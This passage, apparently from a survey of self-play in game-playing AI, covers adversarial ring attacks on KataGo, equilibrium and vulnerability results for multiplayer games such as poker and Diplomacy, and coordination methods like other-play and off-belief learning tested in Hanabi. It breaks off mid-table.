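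The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary loses to amateurs, who have no trouble with its odd positions. This is the cycle that Wang and colleagues were looking for. The adversary's method also worked against other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against. Human experts have used the method to beat several of these programs consistently, so a person can exploit the weakness without access to KataGo's network, once shown how.

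### Attempts to repair KataGo

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the ring attack, and new adversaries beat all of them. The attack looks easy to defend against because it is a single, well-defined idea that a person can explain to a novice, and because Go has no conflict between playing well on average and playing safely.

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its self-play games from positions that contain rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, but further training produced new adversaries that won. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another adversary used a larger, oblong ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536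 visits.

A different adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating a position prevents KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had trained on. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended KataGo, used yet another kind of ring to win 81% of games against it when KataGo had 512 visits.

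Ring attacks have beaten Go programs built on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small local patterns, which might have explained its weakness to attacks that use a large-scale shape such as a ring. But the attacks also beat a Go program of professional strength that Tseng and colleagues trained on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

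The table converts the main results into lower bounds on exploitability, assuming that the players took each colour equally often.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 0.94 |
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 0.82 |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
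| May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 512 | 81% | 0.62 |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | no useful bound |

The defences probably helped, since the later adversaries won less often even after much more work had gone into the attack. But the drop from 0.94 to 0.12 in the table is not a reliable measure of how much they helped, because the rows involve different amounts of search and a lower bound can also fall when the new adversary is worse at finding weaknesses. The 42% in the last row, for example, came from an adversary with about a quarter of the defended program's training budget, and a better adversary might have won most of its games.

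### Why self-play leaves these gaps

The most likely explanation is that self-play rarely reaches the positions an adversary seeks. Both copies of KataGo misjudge rings in the same way, so neither rates moves that lead to one as advantageous, and training provides few examples that would correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Self-play removes weaknesses that the agent can easily find in itself, so the ones that remain are those it is bad at finding.

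In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues gave some reason to expect better. They argued that real-world games of skill are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of ways to play at a given skill level that beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards the tip. If they are right, self-play may cycle between strategies for a while, but an agent that becomes skilled enough should get past most of the cycles.

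Some evidence from training fits this picture. Sokota and colleagues saved 22 versions of Ataraxos at regular intervals and played at least 2,000 games between each pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, with no sign of the endless cycling in the rock-paper-scissors example. But every version came from the same training run, so they probably share many weaknesses. KataGo also grew stronger during training, and that improvement did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack.

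Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the spinning-top account, because the cycle they found includes a player that beats professionals. The adversary has no sensible place on the top, since its games against amateurs put it near the bottom and its games against KataGo put it above every human. The account must still be right at the very tip, because a perfect player can't lose on average to anyone. But KataGo's losses show that a program can be far stronger than all human players and still be well short of perfect play. The account may also fairly describe players who are trying to play well in general. An adversary is trying to beat one particular opponent, so the number of cycles among ordinary strong players is a poor guide to what weaknesses it will find.

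The defences test whether the weakness exists only because such positions were rare in training. Training against the attacks did protect KataGo from the ones it had seen, which supports that explanation. But KataGo kept losing to new versions of the same attack, even after nine rounds in which nearly a fifth of its games were against an adversary. To a human, the versions differ only slightly and are about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to learn each kind of ring separately instead of learning a general idea that covers them all. The gift attack is similar, because it works even though the program's input already marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids. The choice of training positions may therefore explain how the weakness arose, but it persists partly because KataGo fails to generalise, so more varied opponents would address only part of the problem.

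The averaging proof from the previous section also gives little assurance about KataGo, because KataGo plays with its latest network and a search. Ataraxos uses a method with better theoretical support, and the randomness in its training should expose it to a wider range of positions. It would be cheap to test whether Ataraxos still has weaknesses like KataGo's. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and 14% of Ataraxos's budget would be about $1,100.

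## What is left of the guarantee with more than two players or mixed motives?

Self-play has produced a program that beats professionals at six-player poker, though no theorem guaranteed that it would. It has also produced one that beats top players at a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy but does poorly in the full seven-player game against six players trained on human games. Outside two-player zero-sum games, learners with low regret still reach a weak kind of equilibrium, but it doesn't limit how much a player can lose to opponents it did not train with.

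### What low regret still buys

No-regret self-play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium with any number of players and any mixture of interests. Such an equilibrium is a joint distribution over everyone's actions from which no player gains by committing beforehand to a single action. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines it using a mediator. After many rounds of self-play, such a mediator could pick a past round at random and privately tell each player to repeat their own move from it. Regret measures how much a player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play one fixed action, so if every player's regret is low, nobody would gain much by doing this.

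In two-player zero-sum games, the players' overall action frequencies then form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the earlier regret calculation, and *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves it directly.

In other games, the equilibrium may be bad even for the players who trained together. In the prisoner's dilemma, low regret pushes both players towards defection. Regret holds the other players' moves fixed, so it doesn't measure what the players could gain by changing together.

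With more actions to choose from, low regret doesn't even rule out dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the mediator recommends a dominated action a quarter of the time. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that no-regret learners can converge quickly while every player chooses a dominated action in every round. This is possible because the dominated actions can be matched to the other players' current actions well enough that no single fixed action would have done better overall. But the proof relies on adversarially chosen learning rules. MacQueen and Wright note that counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind most poker programs, plays dominated actions less and less often.

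### When the shared history is gone

The mediator matters because players usually no longer have it after training. MacQueen and Wright illustrate the problem with a two-player game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays *a*** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Row plays *b*** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

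Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and tells both players to play *a* or both to play *b*. If both follow the instructions, each averages 0.5. A row player who ignored them would average 0 by always playing *a* and −0.5 by always playing *b*, so following them is best, and the same goes for the column player.

In self-play, the players' shared history can coordinate their actions as a mediator would. For instance, two learners might have come to switch between *a* and *b* in step. A newcomer has no access to that history, so only each player's action frequencies can be extracted for later use. Here, each player plays *a* half the time. If both do this independently, they miscoordinate in half the rounds and average −0.25 each. The row player could then improve to 0 by always playing *a*, so the two policies together are no longer an equilibrium, even though they come from the same one.

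Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, so they have no shared history to lose. But *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which studies self-play in games with several players, reports that there is no general guarantee that no-regret self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in them. Reaching one might not help much anyway. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, describe the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any even spacing is an equilibrium. Think of the ring as a clock face, and suppose that three training runs place players 1, 2 and 3 as follows:

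- The first run puts them at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock.
- The second puts them at 9, 1 and 5 o'clock.
- The third puts them at 4, 8 and 12 o'clock.

If player 1 comes from the first run, player 2 from the second and player 3 from the third, they stand at 12, 1 and 12. Players 1 and 3 are on the same spot, even though all three play their part in a perfect equilibrium from their own run.

### Vulnerability, and a game where it is high

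MacQueen and Wright measure this risk with a quantity they call vulnerability. Let *s* be the set of policies extracted from training, with each player now acting independently. The vulnerability of player *i* is

*u*ᵢ(*s*) − min over *s′* of *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s′*),

where *s′* ranges over the policies that the other players might use instead. It is the most that player *i*'s average payoff can fall when strangers replace the training partners. The strangers may be allowed any policies at all, or only those that other self-play runs would produce. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of zero.

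The guarantee can fail once there is a third player, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. In MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense, player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. An attack on player 0 transfers β to the attacker if player 0 relaxes, and nothing if player 0 defends. Player 1 can take β from player 2 only if player 2 attacks player 0, and vice versa. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

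| What happens while player 0 relaxes | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 alone switches to attacking player 0 | −β | 0 | β |
| Players 1 and 2 both switch to attacking player 0 | −2β | β | β |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gains nothing by switching alone, because whatever it takes from player 0 it loses to player 2. Player 0 has no reason to defend, since nobody is attacking it. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to attacking player 0, it loses 2β. Both attackers would be better off, so they need not be irrational or malicious to switch.

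Player 0 could have defended, which guarantees that it never loses anything. Defending while the other two attack each other is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 for everyone. But once players 1 and 2 have settled on attacking each other, player 0 earns the same by relaxing as by defending, so self-play gives no reason to prefer defending.

### Games that nearly split into pairs

MacQueen and Wright also found a class of games in which self-play is safe. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, one against each opponent, and the player must use the same policy in all of them. If each of those two-player games is constant-sum, the players' individual action frequencies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, so losing the shared history does no harm.

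Offense-Defense is such a game, so a further condition is necessary, which MacQueen and Wright call subgame stability. It requires that, in every equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than a small amount γ by changing strategy in any one of the two-player games, considered on its own. Offense-Defense fails this condition badly, with γ as large as β. If we consider only the game between players 0 and 1, player 1 would gain β by attacking, and only the threat from player 2 prevents it.

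Few real games split exactly. Let δ be the most by which any player's payoff differs between the real game and the closest suitable polymatrix game. With *n* players, MacQueen and Wright proved that

vulnerability ≤ (*n* − 1)γ + 2δ,

provided that the approximate equilibria of the polymatrix game are also stable to within γ. The argument is short. In a polymatrix game, each opponent does damage separately, so the worst case for a player is the sum of the worst cases against each opponent. Each of those is a two-player constant-sum game in which the player is within γ of equilibrium, so an opponent can take at most γ. The 2δ covers the error in approximating two payoffs, the one from training and the one against strangers. In Offense-Defense, *n* is 3, γ is β and δ is 0, so the bound is 2β, exactly what player 0 can lose.

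A second version of the theorem requires the game to split only in the region where trained agents play, and it limits what a player can lose to other trained agents. Some games split only after clearly bad moves are removed. In Bad Card, a toy game from the same work, a player who stays in with a bad card loses the same amount whether one opponent calls or both do, so the loss isn't a sum of separate losses to each opponent. But folding a good card is a clear mistake, and once those folds are removed, the game splits exactly.

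MacQueen and Wright tested the idea on a three-player version of Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. Using a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, they trained 900 sets of policies from different random starting points, in 30 groups of 30. For each group, they fitted the most suitable polymatrix game they could find. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. They then had policies from different runs play together and recorded the largest drop in payoff. The bound was on average 2.51 times that drop, so the actual vulnerability was about 0.01. In a tiny version of the collaborative card game Hanabi, where one player must signal to the others in a code, the vulnerability was about 1, the largest loss possible.

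We can infer little about people or adversaries from the Leduc figure, because every opponent came from the same algorithm and the runs produced fairly similar policies. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that full-size Texas hold'em behaves the same way among good players, but the game is too large for them to test this.

### Can a player at least secure an equal share?

In a symmetric game with *n* players, every seat is alike, so a modest target is to earn at least 1/*n* of the total payoff. In a two-player symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy does this against any opponent. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this fails with three players, using a majority vote game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1.

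Suppose you choose 0 with probability *p*. If both opponents always choose 1, you lose *p* a round on average, and if both always choose 0, you lose 1 − *p*. If you know nothing about them, the best you can do is toss a coin, which still loses an average of 1/2 a round to either pair. So no fixed policy guarantees you the equal share of zero, even against opponents who just repeat the same choice.

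Ge and colleagues prove that a player can be guaranteed an equal share in general only if the opponents all use the same policy and that policy changes slowly enough for the player to learn it and respond. If either condition fails, there are games in which no player can secure an equal share.

The first condition roughly holds on large gaming sites. If a site seats players at random, each opponent behaves on average like the whole pool. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a player's expected payoff at a table of *n* players drawn from a pool of *N* differs from that at a table of identical average players by at most 2(*n* − 2)²/*N*. For six-player tables and a pool of 10,000, the bound is 0.0032.

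Ge and colleagues then tested whether the training methods behind well-known multiplayer programs would secure an equal share against fixed opponents. One method was plain self-play from scratch. The others started self-play from a perfect copy of the opponents' policy, with or without a penalty for deviating from that policy. For comparison, they also ran exponential weights directly against the opponents instead of against copies of the learner.

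In the majority vote game, the opponents chose the second option 51% of the time, so the learner should always choose it too. Exponential weights always learned to do so. The self-play methods ended up on the wrong option in 42–52% of runs, because both options are equilibria and small chance differences early in training determine which one a run reaches.

The second game had 30 players and three actions, A, B and C. If more than 20% of the players choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. The opponents chose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%, so C was the worst choice against them. But when everyone plays C, no player gains by switching, and every self-play run settled on that outcome.

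| Game | Self-play methods, worst outcome | Exponential weights against the real opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| A, B and C with 30 players | −12.67 | +1.00 |

Ge and colleagues designed these games to make self-play fail, and the loss in the first is tiny, so the results don't show how often self-play fails in ordinary games. But starting from a perfect copy of the opponents is not enough if training then continues against copies of the learner. In the second game, self-play moved every learner from the opponents' actual behaviour to an equilibrium those opponents never played. The winning policies are not safe either, since the exponential-weights policy for the majority vote game loses a full point a round to two opponents who always choose the other option.

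### Pluribus at the poker table

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus is the best evidence that self-play can work without a guarantee. Its designers aimed to beat strong human players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, not to find an equilibrium. Pluribus first computed a rough policy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself, using counterfactual regret minimisation and no human data. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

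During play, Pluribus searches for a better policy for the current hand. Its search allows each player to continue with any of four policies: the precomputed one and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. Ataraxos's search instead models the opponent as continuing the way Ataraxos would. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) notes that Pluribus's search had no safety guarantee, and offers one for multiplayer games that depends on quantities computed for each new policy the search produces.

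In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets). Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high rate, but the standard error was 0.025, so the true rate could be anywhere from about zero to twice as high. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015.

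Pluribus came out ahead both when one copy played against a table of humans and when its copies made up the majority. Each player kept a fixed alias, so the professionals could track individual habits and had some chance to find weaknesses. But nobody in these experiments trained an opponent specifically to beat Pluribus, and the KataGo results are a reason not to read much into the absence of a known weakness.

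### DORA and the two versions of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at once. An attack often needs the support of another unit, which may belong to a different player, and the supporting order has to name the exact move it supports. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess what their allies intend.

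Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, by self-play alone. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so DORA starts with a short list of candidate actions, uses double oracle to add variations that would do better, and learns from the result. An idealised form of this procedure provably converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

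DORA was first tested on a popular two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. It played 26 games against five top players, including the one ranked first, and scored 78% after a correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria. But it was still far from optimal. An agent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra candidate actions during play. If the two sides are equally common, DORA's exploitability was at least 0.8 without the extra search and at least 0.7 with it. KataGo was similarly both superhuman and easy to exploit.

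For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new DORA, then seated one copy of an agent with six copies of another. If the two agents were equally good and compatible, the lone agent would score 14.3%. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier programs based on human games, and SearchBot is the stronger of the two.

| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
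| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs, and a lone DORA did not beat 14.3% against six SearchBots, so neither agent is simply better than the other. A lone DORA also does badly among copies of another DORA that differs only in its random seed. The natural explanation is that each training run learned its own way of coordinating. When two neighbours attack a third, they must settle which one attacks and which one supports. Either arrangement works if both follow it, but a player used to the opposite one will support an attack that its neighbour doesn't make.

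The arrangement that training finds seems to depend on where training starts. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent by a similar method, but starting from human games, and it scored 36.3% against six SearchBots and only 3.2% against six DORAs.

Some of DORA's shortfall against SearchBot is probably due to weak play rather than incompatible habits. Seven-player games take much longer to simulate, so this DORA had a smaller network than the two-player one, and it may also have needed more training. In a separate test, a short period of training with the search for new actions raised a similar agent's score against six SearchBots from 3.5% to 8.0%. But weak play can't explain why two runs of DORA both did badly against each other. All of the seven-player opponents were programs, so these games don't show directly how DORA would fare with people.

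The theory of vulnerability may explain why poker and Diplomacy turned out so differently. Poker players have little to gain from coordinating, and many hands soon come down to two players, so the game may be close to a collection of two-player contests. Diplomacy is more like Offense-Defense, because how a player does depends on whom the neighbours attack, and it adds alliances that work only if both sides issue matching orders. But nobody has measured δ or γ for either game at full size, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

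## Why does self-play carry no guarantee in collaborative games?

Self-play in a collaborative game can produce a team that plays perfectly together but whose members fail with anyone else. Many teams may be equally good, and nothing in training favours the one a stranger would fit into. Researchers have found ways to make separate training runs reach compatible policies, and in the card game Hanabi the best agents now score almost as well with partners from other runs as with copies of themselves. But some of those agents score less than half as much when paired with bots trained on human games.

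### Equilibrium selection and the lever game

Any team that earns the highest possible shared payoff is in a Nash equilibrium, since no member could raise the payoff by changing only their own policy. In two-player zero-sum games, each player can use a policy from a different equilibrium without loss. In collaborative games they often can't, as with the two people in the narrow corridor, so they also need a way to settle on the same equilibrium, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection.

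The lever game from the first section shows how self-play ends up with one solution. Matching on any of nine levers gives a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9. If the partner pulls a lever with probability *p*, pulling that lever earns *p* on average, or 0.9*p* if it is the tenth. Against a partner who chooses at random, each of the nine levers therefore earns 0.1 on average, and the tenth earns 0.09.

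Suppose chance raises the probability of pulling lever 4 to 0.12 early in training. Lever 4 is now the best reply, so the learner pulls it more often. The partner is a copy, so it does the same, which makes lever 4 better still. Eventually both copies always pull lever 4, and if either one switched to another lever, it would earn nothing.

Another run might settle on lever 7 in the same way. If all nine levers are equally likely, agents from two different runs match one time in nine and average 0.11. Two strangers who understood this would both pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can distinguish from the others, and they would earn 0.9 every time. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out that this is the only lever an algorithm maximising its own team's score would never choose.

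Pulling the tenth lever is right only if the stranger reasons the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained as a best response to many self-play agents would choose at random among the nine one-point levers. With those partners, a random choice earns only 0.11 points on average, but the tenth lever would earn nothing because no self-play agent pulls it.

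### Other-play

Other-play changes the training objective so that an agent gains nothing from an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. It needs a list of the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ relabels the states, actions and observations without changing the game, so the relabelled actions lead to the relabelled states with the same probabilities and payoffs. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine one-point levers is a symmetry, but the tenth lever must stay fixed because its payoff is different.

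Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' policies and *J* their average shared payoff. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling and every symmetry is equally likely. A team that always pulls lever 4 now scores only 1/9, because the relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine levers equally often. A team that always pulls the tenth lever still scores 0.9, so other-play chooses it. In practice, a programmer can take any self-play algorithm and show each player a differently relabelled version of the game in every episode.

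"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination proves that a policy's other-play score equals what two players would earn on average if each independently picked a random relabelling of it. When designers train their agents separately and share no names for the levers, no learning rule can favour lever 4 over lever 7, so the other-play score is what their agents will earn together. A designer whose partner uses other-play can therefore do no better than to use it too, and no other shared rule would earn the pair more.

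### A game with two other-play solutions

That conclusion assumes that other-play has a single best policy, but Treutlein and colleagues found a simple game in which it has two. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers, scoring 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Before the second round, each sees which lever the other pulled in the first.

Neither the levers nor the players have names, so both players have to start at random, and they match half the time. After a match, they can guarantee another by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. After a miss, they choose at random again. If both players follow the same plan, they average 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. But if one repeats and the other switches, they always miss after a match, and their second-round average is −0.5.

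Other-play can't distinguish between the two plans because each relabelling lasts for the whole episode, so swapping the levers' names leaves "repeat" unchanged. In experiments, other-play learned both plans about equally often, and agents from different runs were often incompatible.

Adding a third lever removes the problem. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which players who match should repeat their choice, since there are now two other levers they might switch to. Players who don't match should both move to the lever neither has pulled. So whether other-play has a unique solution can depend on a detail as small as the number of levers.

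Treutlein and colleagues fixed other-play by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several other-play policies, ranks them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the top one. Their function was a neural network with fixed random weights that turned records of play into numbers. They proved that other-play with this tie-breaker is optimal when players share no labels, and in their experiments it raised cross-play scores close to the best possible.

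They nevertheless rejected their own solution, because designers who agree on an arbitrary ranking have agreed on a convention in advance, which the exercise was meant to avoid. A preference for simple plans would be a more natural tie-breaker, and it would favour repeating. But in another of their games, every best policy under other-play makes one particular player switch levers after a miss. The choice of player seems arbitrary, and it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random again. No tie-breaker can select that random policy, because it scores lower.

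They concluded that the problem needed a new definition, in which designers can agree on the general idea of an algorithm but not on random seeds, settings or code. They admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested something close to this with 22 variants of other-play for the cooperative card game Yokai, which differed in networks, learning schedules and other details. They discarded the 11 variants that played badly even with themselves. Among the other 11, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. Coding details therefore made little difference, at least in this one game and with variants written by one team.

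### Off-belief learning

Some arbitrary signals have nothing to do with symmetry, and the programmer may not know all the symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead controls what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves.

Off-Belief Learning starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. The agent learns a policy π₁ that is the best way to act if every past move came from π₀ and every future move will come from π₁. Because a random player's moves reveal nothing about what that player knows, the agent can use only what the rules reveal directly. If a partner in Hanabi says that a card is green, the agent learns that it is green, but not that it is safe to play.

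They illustrate this with a guessing game. One player, the sender, sees either a cat or a dog and can do one of the following:

- turn a light on or leave it off, for free;
- pay 5 to remove a barrier, so that the partner sees the animal too;
- end the game for 1 point.

The partner then guesses the animal, for +10 if right and −10 if wrong, or stops for 0.5. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code for the animal and score 10. But "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so agents from different runs get −10 about half the time. Under off-belief learning, the partner treats the light as random, so the sender gives up 5 points to remove the barrier. The partner then guesses correctly, and any two agents trained this way score 5 together.

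Training must treat the past and the future differently. An agent trained only as a best response to a random partner would expect a random guess even after removing the barrier, so it would end the game for 1 point.

For a given π₀, the method has only one solution. Let *Q*(*a*) be the average payoff from action *a* under these assumptions. The new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/*T*), where the constant *T* controls how random the policy is. π₀ determines what the player believes before the last move, so that move has exactly one correct policy. The same is then true of the move before it, and so on back to the start. Designers who agree on π₀ and *T* should therefore get the same agent.

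Repeating the process with π₁ as the new π₀ produces a level-2 agent. This agent assumes that its partner's earlier moves came from a level-1 agent, which gives useful hints, so it can infer a little more from those moves. Each level adds one step of inference, and the steps are the same in every run.

The argument requires players to move one at a time. If they move once, simultaneously, as in the lever game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Having them move in turn, with the first move hidden, doesn't help. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it prefers the one-point levers, and the first player comes to prefer them too. Both then choose at random among the nine and average 0.11 points.

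### More randomness in ordinary self-play

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that ordinary self-play can often achieve the same result by changing one setting. Many learning algorithms include a bonus for keeping choices random, much like the penalties used in zero-sum games. They made this bonus far larger than usual and had the agent always take its most likely action after training.

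In one example game, both players choose A, B or C. They get 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Ordinary self-play settles on A or B, so teams from different runs average 0. But against a nearly random partner, A and B each earn about 1/3, while C earns 1. A large bonus keeps the partner nearly random throughout training, so every run learns to prefer C.

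In every collaborative game of finite length, a large enough bonus provably leads training to the same policy from any starting point, and this policy treats symmetrical options alike. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every situation and follows the exact gradient.

However, the shared policy can be poor. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the guessing game, the method works when the penalty for removing the barrier is 3. When the penalty is 8, a sender prefers to end the game because it can't rely on a half-random partner to guess correctly. The method also fails in the lever game, because the tenth lever is the worst choice against a nearly random partner. In Yokai, the agents became fully compatible only when the bonus was so large that they could barely learn the game.

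### Scores in Hanabi

Researchers have tested all these methods on Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to play cards numbered 1 to 5 in order in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game, usually with a score of zero. Some deals make 25 impossible, so even perfect play would average slightly less.

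Agents can easily turn hints into a private code. In the original other-play experiments, one self-play agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The table gives average scores for two players.

| Training method | With itself | With other runs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* |
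| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | same |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | same |
| Other-play with a card-prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 | same |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | Hu and colleagues |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | same |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.30 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Self-play, small randomness bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 | same |
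| Self-play, large randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 | same |

A self-play score is almost useless for predicting how well an agent will play with partners it didn't train with. Most of these methods score about 24 with themselves, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 24.45. The gap can be even wider with more players. In five-player games, Forkel and colleagues' agents with a small bonus scored 24.09 with themselves and 0.32 with agents from other training runs. A large bonus and a different network raised the cross-play score to 23.59.

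Other-play made a large difference, but a simple extra task helped slightly more. In that task, the agent also learns to predict which of its own cards are safe to play or discard, which encourages it to rely on solid information. Other-play's benefit also depends heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. With a different algorithm, Muglich and colleagues found that it raised the cross-play score only from 4.02 to 8.61. They reached 21.64 by widening the list of symmetries to include any relabelling that turns one top-scoring policy into another, even if it changes the rules of the game. Their agents learned these relabellings from experience instead of being given a list.

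The relabelling in Hanabi covers only the five colours, so many other codes remain possible. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play does not rule out this code, because the code treats all the colours alike. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the gap between 23.93 and 15.32 comes from such multiple solutions and not just from imperfect training. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), other-play agents tend to use number hints to mean "play this card". When Hu and colleagues paired agents of this kind with a bot that relied on colour hints, the pairs averaged only 4.05.

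Level 1 of off-belief learning, which uses no conventions, scored almost 21 points. It had identified both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it played. The higher levels scored about three points more and lost little in cross-play.

### What the methods assume about the partner

These methods prepare an agent for a partner whose designer had the same aim and used much the same method. Other-play assumes the partner also trained with other-play, on the same symmetries. Off-belief learning assumes the partner trained with the same starting policy and number of levels. A large randomness bonus works best if the partner trained with a similar one. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines zero-shot coordination as working with new partners trained by the same algorithm.

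People learn differently, and they share a great deal that these methods deliberately ignore. Treutlein and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's question of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. People can often answer it because some places are better known than others, a difference unrelated to the payoffs. Likewise, a person facing a row of real levers might pull the first one, and a partner that had chosen the tenth by reasoning would score nothing.

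People also agree on conventions before they play. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player Hanabi games from an online site, and the players in all of them followed the H-group conventions, a published set of strategies. An agent that has learned to ignore conventions will miss much of what such a player means by a hint.

Early results suggested that agents that did better in cross-play would also do better with human-like partners. Other-play agents did better than self-play agents in a small trial with people. Hu and colleagues paired agents with a bot trained to imitate human games and reported scores of 0.83 for self-play, 8.55 for other-play and 16.76 for off-belief learning. The three methods ranked in the same order in cross-play.

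Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that this pattern does not hold. They used a bot that follows the basic H-group conventions, and human proxies from Dizdarević and colleagues, who had cloned human play and then improved it with self-play that stayed close to the clone.

| Agent | With other runs | With human proxies | With the convention bot |
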